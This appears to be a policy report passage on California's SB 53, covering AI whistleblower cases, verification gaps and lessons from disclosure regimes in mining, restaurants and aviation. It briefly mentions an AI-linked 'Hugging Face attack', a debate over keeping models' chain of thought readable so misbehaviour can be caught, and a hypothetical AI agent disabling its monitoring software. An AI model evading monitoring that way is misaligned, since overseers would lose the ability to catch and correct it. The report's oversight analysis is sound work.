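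Private groups have also sued AI companies without relying mainly on the documents SB 53 requires. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four nonprofits accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX of developing systems they can't control. The complaint opens with warnings from the companies themselves, including one from Anthropic's filing to prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Most of the quoted statements come from interviews, blog posts and that investor filing, which suggests that executives have often been franker elsewhere than SB 53 requires their companies to be. Lawyers at other companies may conclude from the complaint that candor is risky.

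### Nobody has to check

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their promises. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and to catch only fairly egregious cases. It also objects that the act does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already on sale. For these reasons it thinks the act would make a poor national standard, especially because Congress would find it harder than California's legislature to update the law.

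In the first year, a nonprofit raised the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, a journalist asked OpenAI about it, and an academic found the gaps in the changelogs. Nobody had a duty to look for either issue, and only the attorney general could try to make the companies hand over the evidence that would settle the matter.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that the act is meant instead to produce evidence that can inform later laws. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues agree that officials must also be able to verify what companies report.

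California may need better evidence before it can write sensible rules, which is a good answer to the complaint that SB 53 doesn't make companies reduce risks. It is a weaker answer to concerns about verification, because evidence that nobody can check is a poor basis for the next law. If every company reports that its models lack long-range autonomy, lawmakers can't tell whether the danger is small or the tests are easy. It is also hard to say how much of the evidence exists because of the act, since the leading companies were already publishing frameworks and system cards before it passed.

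California's own lawyers have found that published documents give them only limited information. When Bonta sued OpenAI, his office said the incidents it knew about might be "the tip of the iceberg" and, according to the L.A. Times, encouraged anyone with relevant information to come forward.

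## What have AI company insiders revealed?

Attorney General Bonta was appealing to people who might know things his subpoena hadn't produced. Insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken out several times since 2024, but most of the publicly known ones used the press, social media or an open letter rather than going to a regulator.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her finding that the ban lasted for life and that even acknowledging that the agreement existed violated it. Employees who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Futurism quotes Piper's estimate that the equity was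 likely worth millions of dollars.

The secrecy made it hard to interpret a former employee's silence, because a researcher who left quietly might have had no complaints or might have signed a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) quotes a clause that required people to keep the terms confidential "now and forever".

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

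OpenAI soon backed down. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Few insiders' claims since then have been confirmed as solidly, but this one was about contracts, not the dangers of a model.

Jan Leike, who resigned that May as co-head of OpenAI's team for controlling very advanced AI, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He also said his team was struggling to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Checking that claim would require OpenAI's internal figures.

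Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that his company had also routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity and wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies (11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to TIME) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that companies knew a lot about the risks of their systems but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They added that employees could have disclosed these risks, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

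The signatories also explained why ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them. Those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Suppose an employee had learned in 2024 that her company was about to release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. She could have described the danger, but she would have struggled to name a law the company was breaking. California's general whistleblower law would not have protected her in that case, though New York's might have.

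The letter asked companies to promise four things:

- They would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

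SB 53 has since required companies to provide part of the second promise, an anonymous internal channel, but the channel need not be open to former staff or reach an independent organization. The last promise is the most contentious because an employee would have to judge whether the other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed.

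Five signatories still worked at the companies, and four of them, all at OpenAI, withheld their names, which fits the fear of retaliation they described. The letter showed that employees felt silenced, but it didn't disclose any particular incident or test result.

### The complaint to the SEC

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators, partly by making them give up their right to a reward for reporting violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

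A federal rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities law violations to the SEC. The complainants could therefore use a law about illegal conduct to challenge the contracts, but not to ask the SEC to deal with a dangerous model.

Senator Chuck Grassley's office says he also wrote to Altman about the allegedly illegal agreements. The SEC doesn't seem to have announced any finding. The complaint went to a regulator, as whistleblower laws encourage, but the public learned of it only because a newspaper obtained a copy.

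### The executive OpenAI fired in January 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The product was an "adult mode", according to the headline of the Wall Street Journal story they cite. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male employee. She denies discriminating against anyone.

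The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because people in safety jobs raise objections often, and even a firing for an unrelated reason would probably come within weeks of one. It would help to know when the discrimination complaint arrived and whether the people who decided to fire her knew about her objections, but outsiders can't easily find out.

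### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, in posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

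Jacob Coxon told Axios he had worked at Anthropic for four months, and his three years of research were split between Anthropic and another company. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he spent all three years at Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that employees had to stay six months before any equity vested, so he left with none. This makes it harder to argue that he exaggerated how powerful the technology is in order to raise the value of his shares.

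Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to win would lead companies to cut corners later. So he wasn't reporting misconduct or a hidden incident at Anthropic.

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), confirmed part of what Coxon said. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. His reply is good evidence that the fear was real inside the company, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified, because he and Coxon could both be wrong about the future.

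Coxon's resignation still had more visible political effect than most disclosures of facts. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of slowing down. The timing probably helped, because Coxon resigned days after METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack, which he called a "holy s—" moment.

### The three researchers OpenAI fired

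By October 1, 2026, OpenAI had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He and Balesni had also argued for months that OpenAI should keep its models' "chain of thought" readable. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and OpenAI's staff had used it to investigate the attack.

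On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. A week later, the company fired all three in separate 2 p.m. meetings.

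The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons, none of them in writing:

| Researcher | Reason given, according to the researcher | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared company secrets, and had permission to talk to the outside researcher |
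| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI said it had fired three AI safety researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement refers to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described, but doesn't say what it was. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) prints the statement in full. The company also said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), KJZZ's reprint of the NPR report.

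The podcaster Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons look like pretexts because they differ. They might also differ because the three had done different things. The outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, denies giving confidential information to The Information. Without the company's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it punished dissent, a breach of confidence, or both.

The public learned about an argument inside OpenAI that it might otherwise have missed. If a model stops writing out its reasoning, people lose one of their best ways to catch it misbehaving. OpenAI said it agreed that keeping models monitorable needs an industry-wide commitment. The Information's claim about Astra remains unconfirmed.

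The firings may also have discouraged others from speaking. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. His account is secondhand, and he is in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible. On October 31, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

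### Would current law have protected them?

The table applies the state and federal whistleblower laws now in force to each case. The answers are rough because they depend largely on facts that only the companies and the employees know.

| Case | Route | Did anyone confirm the claim? | Would the law protect the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Leak to the press | Yes, Altman did | No |
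| Kokotajlo and Leike | Public resignation | Only partly, as both mainly gave their own judgments | No |
| "Right to Warn" letter | Public letter | Partly, since the exit agreements were real | No |
| SEC complaint | Report to a regulator | No public finding | Probably, under federal securities law |
| OpenAI executive | Objection inside the company | OpenAI disputes that it retaliated | Perhaps, if she reasonably believed the launch was illegal |
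| Coxon | Public resignation | Colleagues shared his fears | No, but he doesn't claim that Anthropic retaliated |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Concerns inside the company and contact with outside groups | OpenAI disputes that it retaliated | Perhaps for the internal concerns, not for the outside contact |

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) mainly criticizes late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who is eligible. Eligibility matters, but in most of these cases the obstacle to protection was whom the insider told. Extending the new protections to every employee and contractor would not have helped anyone who went to a newspaper or posted on X.

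Discussing the three researchers, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Nolan concludes that the researchers likely wouldn't legally qualify as whistleblowers.

The researchers had also raised concerns inside OpenAI. Balesni says he discussed a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible with a senior executive and a board member. He and Korbak were probably covered employees under SB 53 because they worked on monitoring, so they could try to sue under its rules. But a court might decide that a warning about where future designs could lead was too general to count as a report of a specific and substantial danger.

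A product that exposes children to sexual material could do serious harm and still fall far short of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. In California, the executive would therefore have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which requires a reasonable belief that the launch was illegal. In New York, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety would be enough.

Disputes over contact with outside evaluators are likely to increase as companies let more evaluators in. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly does this. Under it, employees should share information with METR's staff except in listed categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. Such a rule protects the company's most valuable secrets and lets employees know in advance what could get them fired. But it also lets the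 company decide what to withhold from evaluators, and a model's design can itself be the safety problem, as Balesni and Korbak argued.

### Do employees know what they can report?

Employees are more likely to use protected reporting routes if they know about them. The Future of Life Institute reported in mid-2025 that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI had done so after the press exposed its exit agreements. Other companies may have published theirs since. AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* mentions that Meta and OpenAI have public channels for reporting concerns, but outsiders need the policy itself to see who investigates a report and what happens if it accuses an executive. SB 53's whistleblower rules don't require a company to publish its policy.

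The only survey of AI insiders on this subject seems to be the AI Whistleblower Initiative's, an anonymous ten-minute questionnaire for current and former employees of frontier AI companies. In the preliminary results, from 2025, insiders were "consistently unaware" of their rights and of their companies' internal reporting channels, and very few trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a report. The group paraphrased one respondent as saying that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about the company's procedures.

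These results are weak evidence, because the group didn't give a sample size or any percentages. Even if 16 of 20 randomly chosen people didn't know their rights, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. This sample wasn't random, since people chose whether to answer, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The group also campaigns for stronger protections. Its results predate SB 53's requirement that companies notify covered employees, so they can't show whether those notices have helped.

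The group suggests requiring a company to show that 90% of a random sample of its employees can correctly answer 80% of a set of non-trivial questions about their rights. This would be a better test than a signed acknowledgment, which shows only that an employee received a letter.

### The reports nobody sees

The known cases are a skewed sample, because the public will probably never hear about an employee who reports a problem to the attorney general, sees the company fix it and keeps her job. Suppose 50 employees report dangers in a year. In 45 cases the company quietly fixes the problem, and in the other five it fires the employee, who then goes public. Newspapers would carry five stories about retaliation, and readers would reasonably but wrongly conclude that reporting nearly always ends badly.

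The public cases could also be biased in the other direction, because employees who signed strict agreements, or who saw a colleague lose her job, may have told no one about their concerns. Those concerns are missing from the public record either way, so the public cases are not enough to determine whether protected reporting usually works.

The California attorney general's first anonymized summary of employee reports, due from January 1, 2027, will count only reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. It will exclude reports that engineers made under the general whistleblower law and any reports made through a company's internal channel. The summary would be most useful if it also showed how many reports led to an inquiry or a change at the company, but the act doesn't specifically require that.

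## What does the record of other industries show?

California's first counts of incident and employee reports aren't due until 2027, and they will be weak evidence of whether the state's act prevents harm. Other industries have had publication duties, whistleblower rewards and confidential reporting for decades, and economists have measured some of the results. The most careful studies of publication duties cover mines and restaurants. There are thousands of both, and government inspectors visit them regularly. Frontier AI has a handful of large developers and no inspectors, so some of these results may not apply to it.

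### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded that year by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about banks. Companies that file reports with the SEC must list their mines' serious safety citations in those reports. American companies also have four business days to announce any order about an imminent danger.

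This information was already public. The federal mine safety agency had been posting citations online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But its website had few visitors, and outsiders often couldn't tell which parent company owned a mine.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) measures what happens when a law only makes public information more prominent. It compares how much safety changed between 2002 and 2013 at 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports and at 23,533 mines whose owners didn't.

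Citations fell by about 11% at the affected mines relative to the others, or roughly one fewer per 100 inspection hours. Injuries fell by 13%. As safety improved, coal miners produced less per hour, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

The two groups of mines followed similar trends before 2010, which makes the comparison more convincing. Minor citations, which companies don't have to report, didn't rise, so inspectors probably weren't downgrading serious citations to minor ones.

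Fear after the disaster is another possible explanation. According to *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, accident rates at mines in the same state fall by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. Such fear would distort the comparison only if it affected the SEC-registered owners more than the others. Christensen and colleagues got similar results when they compared only mines with similar characteristics, so the rule probably improved safety, though perhaps not by exactly 13%.

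Investors seem to be part of the reason. Share prices fell an average of 0.41% after a company announced an imminent-danger order. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when the order appeared in an SEC filing as when it appeared only on the agency's website, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*.

Lawmakers could apply this to AI by requiring developers to put their risk summaries in their financial reports as well as on their websites. It would work best for listed companies, because private companies have no daily share price that could fall. A more serious problem is that AI developers write their own risk summaries, so investors would probably learn much less from them than from mine citations, which government inspectors write.

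### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards to put in their windows. Some of its cities required restaurants to display the cards immediately, and others took months to do so.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of these restaurants. They found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and that a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more revenue than it would have with a B. Before the cards, revenue hadn't responded to hygiene. Since inspectors might have become more generous, they also checked hospital records and found that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

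In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) count nearly 30 jurisdictions that adopted grading after the hospital result. Supporters of grading cited that result in 61% of the policy debates the paper identified.

Ho and his co-authors had believed it too. While designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospitalizations varied too erratically to reveal even a 20% effect. They went back to Los Angeles with much more data and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s. The outbreak, whose main source seems to have been a single egg ranch, was fading just as the grade cards arrived.

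Orange County, next door, didn't grade its restaurants, but its salmonella cases fell at least as fast.

| Year | Cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading in those years, and found an apparent effect just as large. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties, the original method showed a fall in hospitalizations of about 24%, while a corrected version showed a rise of about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

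In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion. They found a pronounced decline in illness relative to central and northern California, but conceded that it was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in neighboring counties too. That could explain some of the fall in 1998, but cases in Orange County were already falling in 1996, before the cards existed. The critics have the better argument on the illness finding.

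Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on inspection scores or revenue. The cards may well have changed how restaurants scored and where people ate, but there is no good evidence that fewer people fell ill. Similarly, AI companies could publish better frameworks every year without making their models safer.

Reliable grades also depend on consistent inspections. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied over 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much for its grades to be reliable. AI evaluators would probably differ more, because they have no standard inspection to follow.

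Where information appeared mattered for restaurants, as it did for mines. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when Yelp, the review website, began showing San Francisco's hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy fell by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the rest. A special alert for the worst restaurants cut intentions to buy by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

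### Factories that report their own pollution

The Toxics Release Inventory resembles AI risk summaries more closely, because companies supply the information themselves. Congress created it in 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Larger American factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

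Some of that fall may not have been real. Factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so they can lower the reported total by changing how they estimate. In 2006, the political scientist Scott de Marchi and the economist James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that some large reported drops didn't appear in the readings.

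In many kinds of real data, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1 and fewer begin with each higher digit, a pattern called Benford's law. The companies' reported figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit this pattern, which suggests that some factories weren't reporting accurately.

Pollution probably did fall, but air-pollution laws also became stricter in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the Inventory caused. The doubts matter more for AI because scientists could check a factory's claims by sampling the air outside, but they have no similar way to check claims about a model that only the company can use. Developers can also mean different things by "high" cyber risk, whereas a pound of lead is the same at every factory.

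### When does disclosure work?

In an influential 2007 book, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argued that a disclosure law does little if any of several steps fails. People must get the information when they are making a decision, in a form they can easily use, and then act on it. Companies must notice the change in behavior and find it worthwhile to improve.

Ho and colleagues point out that the book used restaurant grading as its model case and relied only on the Los Angeles evidence. The reanalysis weakens that example but not necessarily the theory, which fits the mining results quite well. Investors saw the citations in reports they already read, and some sold their shares, which gave managers a reason to make mines safer.

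AI safety documents fit the theory less well. Avoiding a dirty restaurant protects the diner, but a customer who avoids a dangerous AI model can still be the victim of a cyberattack it carries out. Bommasani and colleagues note that individuals can't meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once companies have widely deployed it. So customers have less reason to read a risk summary than diners have to look at a grade. Investors, lawmakers and large buyers who fear being blamed for a disaster are more likely to use the summary.

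The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more skeptical. They called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", a phrase that Ho and colleagues quote. In their view, lawmakers choose disclosure because it is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it. Companies respond with long documents about complicated subjects, and people who already get too many such documents don't read them.

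This describes loan agreements well, and ordinary customers are unlikely to read a 212-page system card either. But AI safety documents can be useful even if only a few dozen experts read them, as long as those experts can get a company, an investor or the attorney general to act. The objection is therefore weaker here than for consumer contracts, though it is a good argument against adding ever more required topics.

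Disclosure can also backfire. Ho and colleagues cite a study of report cards on heart surgery, which found that the report cards made patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected whom to treat. A hospital can improve its death rate by turning away the sickest patients. An AI developer could similarly improve its published results by avoiding the tests its model is likely to fail.

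### Who discovers corporate fraud?

In 2010, the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales published a study of who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17%, more than the media (13%), the companies' auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. Under a federal law against defrauding the government, whistleblowers can receive a share of what the government recovers, and such cases are common in health care. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14% elsewhere. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly.

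The percentages cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so they leave out any that only employees noticed and never reported. Health care may also differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards.

The finding that no single group catches most frauds probably applies to AI too. The 17% figure is harder to apply because fraud is illegal and leaves records that many accountants can interpret, while a dangerous model may be legal and only a few specialists may recognize the danger. Employees might matter more in AI because outsiders see so little, or they might matter less because so few employees know enough to report.

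Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied records of more than a million complaints that employees of American public companies had made through internal reporting systems. Over the next three years, companies with substantially more reports than their peers faced about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements.

The natural explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them, but the study doesn't prove that the reports caused the savings. Good managers might encourage complaints and also avoid lawsuits for other reasons. The study is still a useful warning to AI regulators and directors that staff at a company with no internal reports may be afraid to speak up. However, most of these complaints probably concerned ordinary problems, such as harassment or expenses, and lawsuits are a poor proxy for catastrophes.

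### Paying whistleblowers

The SEC runs the best-known reward program. To qualify, a whistleblower must voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with more than $1 million in penalties and repayments. The award is 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects. It comes from a fund financed by lawbreakers' payments, so taxpayers don't pay for it directly.

The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower. It may pay more to people who also reported inside the company, and less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency reduced eight awards that year for unreasonable delay.

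SEC whistleblower awards have varied a lot (SEC; National Law Review, 2024; Legal 500, *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review*, 2026). A few very large awards distort the average. In fiscal 2024, for example, two people shared about $98 million.

| Fiscal year (to September 30) | Total awards | People paid | Average award | SEC enforcement actions | Penalties and repayments ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
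| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million | 583 | $8.2 billion |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million | 456 | $17.9 billion |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million | 348 | $1.1 billion |

SEC whistleblower awards more than doubled in 2026 while the agency's enforcement fell sharply. Awards can rise as enforcement falls because the SEC often pays them for cases it won years earlier. If the SEC now wins less money, there may be less for future whistleblowers.

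The program also shows how many reports an agency might have to sort. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, but two people sent about 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 people that year and barred five from the program. It received about 26,000 tips in 2026. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblowers' lawyers attribute a surge in tips to artificial intelligence.

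These figures don't prove that rewards reduce fraud, because nobody knows how many of the recipients would have reported without a reward. But some tips clearly helped. In one case, a whistleblower's information led the SEC to open an investigation into a possible ongoing fraud, and the SEC paid the whistleblower about $2 million.

An AI whistleblower award program couldn't simply copy these rules. California's maximum penalty for a violation of its transparency act is $1 million, so a case with a single violation would fall just short of the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, the award would be $100,000 to $300,000, while a researcher at a leading AI company may have millions of dollars in equity to lose.

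Paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty also creates the wrong incentives for preventing a disaster. An employee whose warning stops a dangerous release before the company breaks any law would get nothing, and an employee who knows of a violation might get more by waiting for it to grow, even with a deduction for delay. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by paying a fixed award for information that leads a company to fix a serious danger, though somebody would have to judge how serious the danger was.

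### How pilots report their mistakes

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to an airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it confidential accounts of mistakes or near misses. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, first tried to collect the reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess to their own regulator.

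A pilot who accidentally flies at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA within ten days. NASA's staff remove her name from the report and send her a dated receipt. If the FAA later learns of the violation by other means, the FAA can record it but won't fine her or suspend her license. She loses this protection if the violation was deliberate, involved a crime or an accident, or showed that she wasn't qualified to fly. She also loses it if the FAA has found her in violation in the previous five years.

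NASA then warns the responsible authorities about urgent hazards, puts anonymized reports in a searchable public database, and publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from them. A pilot at one airline can therefore read how a crew at another nearly crashed.

The system has received more than two million reports, but this total doesn't measure how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about one airport might mean that the airport has become more dangerous or only that its pilots have become more conscientious about reporting.

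The AI industry could fairly easily adopt two features from other industries: a focus on near misses and detailed public lessons. California's incident rules leave out most near misses. Detailed lessons would help other developers much more than a yearly count of incidents. For example, if a public report explained how an AI agent had found a way to disable its monitoring software, other developers could check their own software for the same weakness.

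Anonymity would be much harder to preserve than in aviation because there are so few AI companies. Cal OES's annual report will have the same problem. Limited immunity also needs more care when a company files the report. A pilot's honest mistake is usually brief, whereas a developer might knowingly run a risky test for weeks and then file a report to avoid a penalty. The aviation rules would deny the developer protection for a deliberate violation, but investigators would have to prove what the company knew.

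### What tobacco and oil companies knew

Bommasani and colleagues use the tobacco and energy industries to show what can happen when companies keep their own evidence of harm to themselves. They stress that they aren't accusing AI companies of the same motives.

Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasized uncertainty. One executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." The first warning the government required on cigarette packs, in 1966, said only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied for this warning and against stronger ones, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

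Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' deception. In 1998, the four largest manufacturers settled with the attorneys general of 52 states and territories at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies also had good evidence about climate change. In 1968, a report for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade group, linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. In 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the risks, six months after an engineer told its task force that climate change could stop world economic growth.

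Both cases are good evidence that companies can mislead the public for decades about dangers they understand. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because the working group chose them knowing how they ended, and companies that find a danger and disclose it rarely become famous.

The public also knew something about the dangers in both cases. Independent researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and a 1954 American Cancer Society study found a 52% higher death rate among smokers. Scientists could count the deaths without the companies' help. They can't study an unreleased AI model this way, so company secrecy could do more damage in AI than in tobacco, at least until someone gets hurt.

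A law like California's might not have worked against the tobacco companies. Its ban on misleading statements might have made their public denials riskier, but a company could still have written a summary full of honest-sounding doubt. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disclosure needs independent verification.

They praise pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, and cite an estimate that seat belts have saved over 8,900 lives a year in the United States. These examples support an even stronger conclusion, because all three rely on rules about the product itself and not just on companies publishing their approach to safety.

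### Few companies and rare disasters

Even a very effective AI safety law might never produce results as clear as those from the mines. Suppose each of ten large developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a law cuts this to 1%, a much larger improvement than the mining rule achieved. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be 0.98^100, or about 13%, without the law and 0.99^100, or about 37%, with it.

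A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be less than three times as likely with the law as without it. Most researchers would want stronger evidence, and even this much would take ten years to collect. Researchers studying restaurants had the same problem even with far more data. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues noted that a small number of outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospitalizations, so sound methods couldn't detect even fairly large effects.

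AI researchers also have no good comparison group. The mining study could use the 23,533 mines to which the rule did not apply, but California requires nearly every large American developer to publish a framework. Whistleblower protections differ more between states, so researchers could in principle compare employees in California and New York, though there may be too few employee reports in either state to learn much.

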